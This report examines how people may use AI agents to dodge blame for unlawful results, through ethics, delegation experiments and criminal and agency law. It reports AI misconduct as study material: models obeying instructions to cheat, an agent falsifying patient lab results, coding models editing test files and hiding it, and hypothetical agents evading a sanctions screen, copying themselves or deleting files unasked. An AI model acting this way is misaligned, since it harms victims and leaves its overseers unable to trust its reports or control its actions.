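# Responsibility laundering through AI agents and the law against circumvention

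## What responsibility laundering means and what AI agents change

Responsibility laundering means using an intermediary to get a forbidden result while avoiding blame or liability for it. The intermediary can be a person, a company or a program. For example, a manufacturer that may not pay bribes might hire a consultant who pays them, or a trader who may not sell to an embargoed country might sell to a dealer in a neighboring country who resells there. The term comes from money laundering, in which criminals hide the source of illegal cash by mixing it with the takings of an honest business.

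Tax law, criminal law and sanctions law (the rules that forbid dealings with listed countries, firms and persons) each have doctrines against responsibility laundering by people and companies. AI agents raise the problem again. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or making purchases and payments, with little human review of each step. The person or company for whom it acts is its principal, and the company that develops the agent or offers it to others is its provider. Unlike a consultant or a dealer, an AI agent cannot go to prison, so accountability depends on whether the law can reach the people behind it.

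Adam Schiavi, a physician at Johns Hopkins, applied the phrase "responsibility laundering" to AI agents in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). He meant the excuse "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it." His example is a dispute over Matplotlib, a software library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains it, rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent then researched and published an article attacking him. The person responsible for the agent later wrote to Shambaugh anonymously that the bot had acted on its own with little oversight. That may well be true, but someone who had ordered the attack would write the same thing, and an anonymous message gives no way to tell which happened.

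### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham developed an earlier and more careful version of the idea in philosophy, which they have called "agency laundering" since 2019. Their chapter *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2021) gives a full definition. On their view, being morally responsible for something means that others may demand an account of it from you, including your reasons and intentions, and laundering blocks that demand.

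Their simplest example is a department chair at an invented university who wants to abolish "phlogiston studies." The chair has the power to do it alone but would rather not face the phlogiston scholars. So the chair hands the decision to a committee, having filled it with people who want the same thing, and when the complaints arrive replies that the committee decided. The definition has five conditions, and the chair meets all of them:

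1. The launderer is morally responsible for some domain. The chair has charge of the curriculum.
2. The launderer ensures that some other process, person or entity has causal responsibility in that domain, meaning that it is a key part of the explanation of what happens. The courses disappear because the committee voted.
3. The launderer ascribes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what the intermediary does. Appointing a committee implies that it will weigh the evidence.
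4. In this way the launderer obscures the extent of its own causal responsibility. The chair's engineering of the vote drops out of sight.
5. As a result, the launderer fails to account adequately for events within the domain. Colleagues hear why there was a committee and never hear why the chair wanted the courses gone.

The last condition distinguishes laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues vary the story with another chair who has the same opinion of phlogiston studies and knows that any full committee would vote them down, but who delegates out of a real commitment to shared government. That chair launders nothing, because forming the committee is the only act the chair has to account for. The two chairs could look identical from the outside. They differ in why they delegated, which is hard to prove, and the same difficulty arises in the legal cases.

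Software can take the committee's place. In 2017 journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook's automated advertising system offered an antisemitic audience category with more than 2,200 members, then suggested other categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues believe her but still count the case as laundering, because Facebook had set up the system, saved the cost of human review, and then directed scrutiny to the algorithm. Under their definition, a launderer must have put the computer in place and vouched for it, as well as blamed it.

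The moral concept of agency laundering does not quite match the legal problem. Responsibility laundering starts from a result that the law forbids, whereas the chair was free to abolish the courses. Agency laundering also depends on obscuring something, but if an offense requires knowledge, a principal who has arranged to know nothing can disclose every fact and may still go free.

### Gaps, many hands and lawful avoidance

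Laundering presupposes that somebody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, described situations in which nobody is. He argued that responsibility depends on control. An operator who follows a machine's manual knows what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division. Matthias imagined an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and no operator chose it, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

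Several philosophers dispute that responsibility gaps exist, as *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* recounts. Rubel and colleagues leave the question open, but they point out that a manufacturer who claims there is a responsibility gap may be laundering responsibility by making that claim. They also mention the person who sets up a system expressly to avoid being held to account. A gap of that kind results from someone's decision, so one can ask who made it.

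In the problem of many hands, several people are to blame for a harm, but it is hard to find out who is to blame for what, and how much. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was poor. More investigation can help in such cases, but not in a true responsibility gap, where there is no culprit to find. Someone laundering responsibility may hide among the many people involved, or bring in more people for that purpose.

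Some uses of an intermediary are lawful. A company barred from buying a part from one country can hire a broker to find permitted stock, or redesign its product to use another part. It avoids the rule by not doing what the rule forbids, and it can say so openly. The problem arises when the forbidden result still happens and the only change is who or what brings it about.

### The legal vocabulary

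Most serious crimes require both an act and a mental element, or mens rea, which is the state of mind specified by the offense. A buyer who pays a supplier on a sanctions list intends the breach if the purpose is to pay that supplier, and knows of it if aware that the supplier is listed. A reckless buyer sees a serious risk of a breach and pays anyway, while a negligent buyer misses a risk that a careful buyer would have noticed. Prosecutors generally have to prove both the act and the mental element against the same defendant. This makes an intermediary attractive, because a buyer who knows that the supplier is listed can leave the payment to someone who doesn't. Attribution is the legal step that treats an act done by one actor or device as the act of another, and it can connect the payment to the buyer who knew.

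In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must usually prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may seek a prison sentence. Civil liability requires less proof and normally results in a payment, either compensation to the injured party or a penalty to a regulator.

Two kinds of liability matter especially for AI agents because they seem to need no guilty principal. Strict liability requires no proof of knowledge, intent or carelessness, though the harmful act must still count as the defendant's in some way. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship. For example, under the rule called respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job.

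Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software. An employer's liability ordinarily derives from a wrong the employee committed, but legally a program commits no wrongs. The legal definition of an agent quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) also requires the agent to consent to act under the principal's control, which software does not do. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a startup founder who hires AI agents instead of staff and leaves them without oversight, and it treats the difficulty of holding the founder vicariously liable as unresolved. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes Lior's proposal to amend agency law to recognize programs as agents and make their principals strictly liable.

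Contract law is an example of what can happen without such a reform. According to *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021), under German law a software agent lacks the legal capacity to act, so it cannot be liable for a breach. If its operator can show that they broke no duty of their own, the other party bears the loss.

No one can put the agent itself on trial either. Under current US law, AI systems are not legal persons with their own rights and duties, as Alexander and Caviola (2026) explain in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) finds that they lack the personhood, the capacity to act in the legal sense, and the guilty mind needed for a criminal charge. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws against AI personhood. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), for instance,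 forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize it. One motive for such laws is fear of responsibility laundering. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma presented it as a way to stop companies shifting "accidents onto the AI," as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports.

Scholars and commentators disagree about whether these bans are wise. Waltermann argues that legal responsibility is a human construct, so lawmakers could hold an AI system and the people behind it responsible together, and nobody could avoid responsibility. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of corporation, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, with assets that a court could take. Schiavi, in Undark, fears that even limited personhood would give people a legally recognized way to escape responsibility. The corporate design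 partly addresses his worry because the owners stay on record, but it is only a proposal. For now, only a human or a company can be held liable for an AI agent's conduct.

### What changes when the intermediary is an AI agent

A human purchasing clerk whose manager orders a payment to a sanctioned supplier may refuse, because the clerk could go to prison too. That fear can stop the payment even if no one ever investigates. An AI agent has no such fear, and Lauwaert and Oimann see no point in holding something responsible if other people's reactions cannot affect it. Arbel and colleagues answer that a competent agent would hold back if a sanction set back its goals, whether or not it felt anything. But a court would need something to take away from the agent, which is why they propose a corporation. In the meantime, the restraint has to come from training. A provider can build an agent to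 refuse unlawful orders, or can build what *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses as "AI henchmen," which serve their principals regardless of legality.

Prosecutors often work their way up an organization by offering a junior participant, such as a clerk, a lighter sentence in return for testimony against whoever gave the orders. They cannot offer this deal to an AI agent, because it faces no sentence. The agent can generate an account of what it did, but it cannot swear to that account or face a perjury charge if the account is false.

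AI agents can also increase the number of actors involved in a decision. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network without authorization. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the householder cannot find out which of the others approved the connection. Anyone who wanted to hide who made a decision by involving many people used to have to hire them, but copies of software are cheap. The developer is also involved, because an agent follows the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's. Krook therefore calls the developer "a third person in the room."

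The householder in this story really did not know. In a long task, an agent makes many decisions that no human reviews, and sparing people those decisions is the point of delegating. "I had no idea it would do that" is therefore true more often of an AI agent than of a clerk, which also makes it more believable when it is false. Outsiders may be inclined to accept it. In the experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causal responsibility to the AI when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means.

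Delegation to an AI agent can, though, be easier to trace than delegation to a person. A manager and a clerk can agree on something in conversation and leave no record. An agent works through software that can store every instruction, message and payment with a timestamp, and an investigator who has that log may learn more about the delegation than any witness could tell. But the principal or the provider often controls whether the log exists. As a remedy, Schiavi proposes in Undark that each action be traceable to a publicly named person who authorized the agent and remains answerable for it.

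### Four test cases

This report compares the legal doctrines by applying them to four versions of one purchase. A company that makes industrial machinery needs a batch of parts. Export rules restrict the sale of these parts, and few suppliers can sell them lawfully. The company gives the job to an AI purchasing agent that can search for suppliers, negotiate by email and pay from the company's account. In every version, the parts arrive and a payment reaches a supplier that the company may not deal with because it is on a sanctions list. No employee reviews that payment before it goes out.

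1. *Ordered breach.* A manager names the sanctioned supplier and tells the agent to buy from it.
2. *Results-only instruction.* The manager gives the agent a price and a deadline and nothing else. The manager knows that a lawful purchase on those terms is unlikely.
3. *Avoided knowledge.* The agent comes with a screening tool, which checks each payee against the sanctions lists, and with logs of its messages and payments. The company suspects that sanctioned firms are active in this market. It switches off the tool and the logs before the agent starts, and nobody at the company learns whom the agent paid.
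4. *Unforeseen breach.* The company leaves the screening and the logs on, tells the agent to buy only from lawful sellers, sets a spending limit and tries it out on smaller orders. When the screening tool rejects the sanctioned supplier, the agent places the order through a reseller that the tool accepts, and the reseller passes the money on. The company discovers this afterward, from the logs.

The ordered breach is the baseline case, because a doctrine that cannot reach a manager who typed the order is of little use against anyone subtler. The unforeseen breach is arguably not laundering at all, since the company was not trying to get the forbidden result. It is closest to Matthias's elevator example, and the dispute there is over who should bear the loss when something unexpected happens. The main dispute is over the results-only instruction and the avoided knowledge. In both, the company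 separates its own state of mind from the agent's act, by saying too little in the first case and by refusing to look in the second.

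## Evidence that delegation to AI loosens conduct and moves blame

Responsibility laundering through AI agents is a practical problem only if people are more willing to get a forbidden result through an agent than directly, and if others blame them less when they use one. Economists tested both claims on human intermediaries before anyone tested them on AI.

### Human intermediaries

In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which a principal either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that both parties feel less responsible, the principal because they did not choose the amount and the agent because they were only carrying out orders.

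In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame. Groups of four students in Zurich divided 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to the other two. The first player could also let the second player choose. Afterward, one of the other two could spend a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

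First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated the choice and the delegate chose that split, they lost only 1.31 and the delegate lost 3.96. First players seem to have expected this, since 17 percent delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56 percent when somebody could. When Bartling and Fischbacher ran the game for ten rounds, punishers did not get harsher on delegators, and delegation became more common.

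Unlike these delegates, an AI agent can't lose points. A version of the game closer to delegating to an AI let the first player delegate only to a computerized die, which had a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair split. First players lost 2.98 points if the die picked the unfair split, compared with 4.64 if they chose it themselves. Delegating to the die removed about a third of the punishment, compared with more than two thirds for delegating to a person.

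Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility, which predicted the punishments better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. A player is responsible for a bad outcome to the extent that the player's move made it more probable. If the probability was *p* at the start and *q* after the first player's move, and the bad outcome then happened, the first player's share is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*). Given how people actually played, the unfair split had a probability of about 39 percent at the start. Delegating raised it to 40 percent and the delegate's choice raised it to 100, so the delegator's share was about 2 percent. (The punishers were less forgiving. Of the points they took from the two players, about a quarter came from the delegator.)

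The same calculation gives a very different answer for the results-only instruction, in which a manager sets a price and deadline that a lawful purchase is unlikely to meet. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a breach from 5 percent to 90 percent. The manager then accounts for 85 of the 95 points between 5 percent and certainty, or about 89 percent. This share applies if the AI agent counts as a decision-maker. If the agent instead counts as a chance device, like a die, the manager's share is 100 percent, because Bartling and Fischbacher assume that chance cannot be responsible for anything.

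### What people ask machines to do

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test with machines, a set of 13 experiments. Most used a die-roll task in which participants watched ten rolls on a screen and reported the numbers. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

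In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people in the US to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Fully honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Training examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated, or all sixes | about 50% |
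| High-level goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. The rates were almost the same among those who delegated.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial toward profit asks only for money and leaves the program to work out which numbers to change, so they never have to write an explicit lie such as "if the die shows 1, report 6."

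The size of the drop should be discounted somewhat. Only the extreme "accuracy" setting counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial by a single notch counted as a partial cheat. The main results did hold when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead. The 95 percent starting point is also unusually high. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reports that 40 to almost 70 percent of participants in such experiments are usually fully honest. The rolls were shown on a screen, where the experimenters could see them too, and this tends to make people more honest.

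About half of the participants delegated whichever method they were offered, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more to do so when the method was vague. Participants apparently did not seek an excuse, though many used one when the dial provided one. The experiment also imposed no penalty for lying, so they had no punishment to avoid by delegating. Bartling and Fischbacher's first players did face punishment, and they delegated far more often because of it.

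Of the four test cases, these findings matter most for the results-only instruction. A manager who gives an AI purchasing agent a price and a deadline does roughly what the participants did with the dial, which is to name the result and leave the method open. The manager's instruction is, if anything, vaguer. The dial set profit against accuracy, so turning it all the way to profit was a fairly plain request for false reports, whereas the manager specifies only a price and a deadline, with no reference to lawfulness. That makes the instruction easier to give with a clear conscience and harder for a prosecutor to use as evidence of intent.

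People normally instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine. Participants said they wanted cheating in about 25 percent of the instructions, roughly the same as with explicit rules, and they wanted no more of it from the machine than from the human. In a later tax experiment, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, slightly less than the 85.0 percent they wanted human agents to declare. People seem to cheat more because the instruction is vague, and the machine seems to matter mainly because it can accept very vague instructions. Similarly, when Protte and Mir Djawadi had either a machine or a person check die-roll reports, people cheated by larger amounts under the machine only when the checking procedure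 was opaque.

Principals can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents and let them pick one. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company could do the same by buying whichever purchasing agent has the best record of hitting its targets, and there would be no instruction showing why it chose that agent.

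Participants in these experiments could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die, and nobody broke a law or risked a fine. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating in die-roll tasks predicts real misconduct such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales. But a purchasing manager has far more to gain and to lose from a breach, and the experiments cannot show which would weigh more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegation to AI makes people more or less honest over time as an open question. Iyad Rahwan coauthored both papers.

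### What machines do when asked

A dishonest instruction has no effect if the agent refuses it. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions from their third study to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. They paid the people up to 50 cents for doing what the principal wanted. Both the people and GPT-4 nearly always carried out honest instructions. When the principal wanted ten sixes, about half of the people reported the rolls honestly and gave up the bonus, while GPT-4 nearly always obeyed. The difference remained when each kind of agent received the instructions written for the other, so it did not come from how people write to machines.

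They then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, which was subject to a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Lying now took money from a charity, and the models complied less often. Four models carried out, on average, about 60 percent of the instructions to declare nothing, compared with about 95 percent of the fully dishonest instructions in the die-roll task. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of such instructions across the two tasks. This supports the earlier point about the clerk who may refuse an unlawful order, because many of the human agents refused even though they didn't face prison.

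Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings, or guardrails, against cheating: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that the user does not see, or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest under all six combinations. The three newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) went on cheating in most cases unless the flat ban came at the end of the user's message. The ban in that position was also the most effective in the tax task. There, the milder reminders worked too when placed in the user's message, except with Llama.

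The most effective guardrail, an explicit ban on the specific misconduct, is therefore also the least likely to be in place. A manager who wants a breach will not forbid it, and a provider would have to anticipate each kind of misconduct and write a ban for it. The company in the unforeseen breach case told its agent to buy only from lawful sellers. The manager in the results-only instruction case left that sentence out, and the omission might have led to the breach.

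These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their instructions more or less asked them to lie. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break rules when the principal asks only for a result. Its updated figures cover twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20. Each of the 40 workplace tasks had rules for the agent to respect and a performance target that gave it an incentive to break them. In one, an agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 attributed the other 25 patients' lab results to "data entry errors" and overwrote the results with values that passed.

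Each task came in two versions. One demanded the result ("we must ensure"), and the other only mentioned that good things would follow from it. The softer wording lowered the rate of violations for eight of the twelve models, raised it for three and left one unchanged. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 69.2 percent of runs when the prompt demanded the result and in 56.4 percent when it did not. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 17.5 percent with the demand to 25.0 percent without it. A manager who softens an order in this way leaves a more innocent-looking record, but with most of these models the chance of a breach is not much lower.

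Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, so agents that follow the rules under this kind of pressure were already available. That makes a company's choice of agent more important, whether or not it wants to stay within the law. As Li and colleagues say, the results don't show how often deployed agents break rules, because they designed the tasks to create temptation and left loopholes in some of them. The agents also had explicit rules to follow, as they do in the unforeseen breach but not under the results-only instruction.

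The principal may really not know that a breach of this kind has happened. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models received coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Some edited the test file, and others rewrote their solution to satisfy a faulty test. Pressure in the prompt multiplied the odds of cheating by about 1.8, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be close to zero. The models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 cheating episodes (27 percent). If purchasing agents report in the same way, a manager who gives a results-only instruction will often hear only that the parts have arrived.

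### Where mock jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher's punishers treated a human delegate very differently from a die. An experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of which of the two an AI system resembles in people's eyes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in tort cases, which are civil claims for compensation. Each participant judged two of four scenarios:

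- A voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos makes a fake kidnapping convincing.
- A man follows an AI-written weight-loss plan that a friend gave him, despite his kidney problems.
- An editor gives an unpublished manuscript to an AI system, and its contents leak.
- An AI system deletes a business's files from a shared server without asking anyone.

In the first phase, the jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that offers it. (Nguyen and colleagues call that company the "deployer"; it corresponds to the provider in the test cases.) In the second phase, the jurors learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided all the fault again among the other three.

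About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario, most often in the manuscript and deleted-files cases, where the provider had contributed to the harm. One juror in the deleted-files case gave the AI 65 percent of the fault and saw no reason to blame the company behind it separately, which is the response that someone laundering responsibility would want. Most jurors, though, gave the AI no fault in any scenario, treating it more like the die.

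Nguyen and colleagues then looked at where the AI's share of the blame went in the second phase. They call any part that went to the victim or the user instead of the provider "blame leakage". Three jurors in the manuscript case happened to start from identical figures, so they are easy to compare.

| Fault, in percent | Victim | Provider | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
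| If the provider absorbed the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second phase, first juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second phase, second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second phase, third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror moved all 15 of the AI's points to the provider, raising its share from 40 to 55, so nothing leaked. The second scaled up everyone's share in proportion, which gave the provider 40 of the remaining 85 points, or 47 percent. That is 8 points less than 55, so 8 points leaked, 2 to the victim and 6 to the user. The third lowered the provider's share from 40 to 30, so 25 points leaked.

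Leakage costs victims money because courts in many US states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first juror's figures, $88,000 under the second's and $75,000 under the third's.

Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 of the judgments that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed. In 71 of these (73 percent), blame shifted to the user alone (31), the victim alone (23), or both (17). This figure assumes that the provider should absorb the AI's entire share, as an employer does for an employee. American courts more often divide the share of a party who cannot pay among the others in proportion to their fault, and the second juror's allocation was consistent with that rule. Counting only departures from proportional division, blame shifted in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent.

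Even the lower figure may be too high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may just be jurors changing their minds. They also did not test the cases with a human employee in the AI's place, so the study cannot show whether an AI system draws more blame away from a company than an employee would.

In the four test cases, the user is the company that buys the parts. The results are not especially encouraging for such a company, because the jurors who took blame away from the AI often gave it to the user. The change was better for providers. But the scenarios all concerned unintentional harm, so these jurors never judged a principal who wanted the bad result and used an AI system to get it.

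Nguyen and colleagues suggest making negligent providers and users jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full compensation from either. That would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 judgments where some of the blame shifted to the victim and to no one else, because the victim's own share is deducted from the compensation first.

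## Whose act it is when software carries it out

In most cases it is clear who acted. The defendant signed the check or drove the car, and the dispute is about what the defendant knew. When an AI agent does the work, the court must first decide whose act it was. If a manager tells an agent to buy from a sanctioned supplier, the manager has typed an instruction, but the agent makes the payment. What the manager or the company knew matters only if the payment counts as the act of one of them.

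### The innocent agent

Someone who helps with another person's crime is an accessory, and an accessory's guilt ordinarily depends on the other person having committed the crime. Under this rule alone, people could escape guilt by getting an unknowing person to do the work. Suppose a doctor swaps a patient's medicine for poison and a nurse unknowingly injects it, killing the patient. The nurse has not committed murder, so the doctor is not an accessory to murder. The innocent-agent doctrine instead treats the doctor as the killer and the nurse as the doctor's instrument.

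An early example is the English case of *Saunders and Archer*, from the 1570s. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife, and Archer advised him to use poison. Saunders gave her a poisoned roasted apple. She ate a little and passed the rest to their small daughter, while Saunders looked on and did nothing for fear of giving himself away. The child died. The mother had handed her the poison unknowingly, and Saunders was the one guilty of murder. Lawyers cite the case more often for the rule that an intent to kill one person carries over to another. Archer was not guilty as an accessory, because he had advised on a different killing.

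*Cogan and Leak* (1976) took the doctrine further. Leak brought Cogan home to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. The English Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's rape conviction because the jury had found that he believed she consented. It upheld Leak's conviction and added that prosecutors could have charged him as the perpetrator, with Cogan's body as his instrument. Treating Leak as the perpetrator is awkward because rape is a bodily act and he had not performed it. The same problem arises with software whenever an offense requires the defendant to do something, such as "access" a computer.

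In the 1937 case *United States v. Giles*, a bank teller hid a shortage by holding back customers' deposit slips, so the bank's bookkeepers unknowingly made false entries in the accounts. The US Supreme Court upheld the teller's conviction for making the false entries, although he had never touched the books.

### Acting through "another person"

Legislators have since written the doctrine into statutes, and the wording varies in a way that matters for AI agents.

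| Provision | Whom it covers | Must the intermediary be a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), for US federal crimes | Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offense "if directly performed by him or another" | No such requirement |
| Model Penal Code § 2.06(2)(a), a template for US state codes | Anyone with the required mental element who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in the conduct | Yes |
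| Securities Exchange Act § 20(b) | Anyone who does an unlawful act "through or by means of any other person" | Yes |
| German Criminal Code § 25(1) | Anyone who commits the offense personally or "through another" | Yes, as German lawyers usually read it |

Section 2(b) is the easiest to apply to an AI agent. A prosecutor must show that the defendant willfully caused the act, and that it would have been a crime if the defendant or anyone else had done it directly. A manager who may not pay a sanctioned supplier directly therefore may not cause an AI agent to pay it. The wording also fits longer chains, such as an AI agent that hires an unknowing human courier. Because the words "if directly performed by him or another" put a hypothetical person in the agent's place, a defense lawyer's objection that only a person can perform an "act" looks weak.

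The other three provisions seem to leave software out. The Model Penal Code and the Exchange Act define "person" to include humans and organizations, and an AI agent is neither. Courts also tend to read criminal statutes narrowly. A trader who uses an AI agent to manipulate a share price is therefore not acting through "any other person" in the ordinary sense.

This gap matters less than it appears to, because prosecutors need no special rule for tools. Someone who sets a trap for a neighbor, or sets a dog on him, commits the assault directly. German lawyers likewise treat using an animal or a machine as direct commission and reserve "through another" for human intermediaries. If an AI agent is a tool, its user is the direct perpetrator and the words "another person" do not apply.

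*United States v. Coscia* (2017) shows that a person can be held directly responsible for orders that software places. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer write programs that placed large orders and canceled them within a fraction of a second to move prices in his favor. The appeals court upheld his conviction for fraud and for spoofing (placing orders with the intent to cancel them). Software placed each order, but no one disputed that the orders were Coscia's. The programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for.

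Coscia had chosen the method himself, though, and the programs only repeated it, whereas an AI agent may choose a method its user never thought of. If the intermediary is human, such a choice can break the chain of causation. In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the British House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the other man had freely and knowingly injected himself. An AI agent's choice is not the free act of a responsible person, so the *Kennedy* rule does not protect the user. The user can still argue that the agent's choice was too unusual to count as a consequence of the instruction. That argument is stronger if the user did not foresee the breach than if the user ordered it.

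Direct commission also fits some offenses better than others. Homicide only requires that the defendant caused a death, by almost any means. An offense of "accessing" a computer or "making" a payment describes an action, and two people may have contributed to that action through the same software. Calling the software a tool doesn't settle which of them was using it.

### Employees, agents and the missing wrong

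Companies act mostly through employees, so the law has rules for attributing employees' acts to them. In the US these rules extend to crimes. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had arranged, and since then a company has been liable for crimes its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee's state of mind counts as the company's.

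A company's instructions to obey the law are not necessarily a defense when an employee breaks it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the purchasing agent of a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. The threat violated antitrust law and company policy, and his superiors had told him not to take part in such a boycott. The appeals court still upheld the company's conviction.

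If the hotel had used an AI purchasing agent, this reasoning would not have applied, because the company's guilt depended on an employee's guilt and software cannot be guilty. Civil claims based on vicarious liability face the same problem. The tests for whether an employee acted within the scope of employment are no easier to apply to software. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, traces them to *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English case that distinguished a servant running his master's errand from one on a "frolic" of his own. The modern version excludes conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so it depends on an intention that an AI agent may not have.

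The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, avoids the problem by not treating programs as agents. In a passage that Wu quotes, it classes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." This is enough for contracts. If a company's software places an order, the company has placed it, and guilt is not at issue. For wrongs, it settles only half the question, because it attributes the act to the user but does not supply the mental element. Ayres and Balkin, whom Wu also cites, would therefore hold people who employ AI programs to objective standards of conduct, so that intent would matter less.

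*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small example of an objective standard. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a traveler could claim the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal in British Columbia took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the website accurate. The airline was liable for its own carelessness, even though the chatbot had committed no wrong. However, a small-claims tribunal does not bind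 other courts, and an offense that requires knowledge would have been harder to prove.

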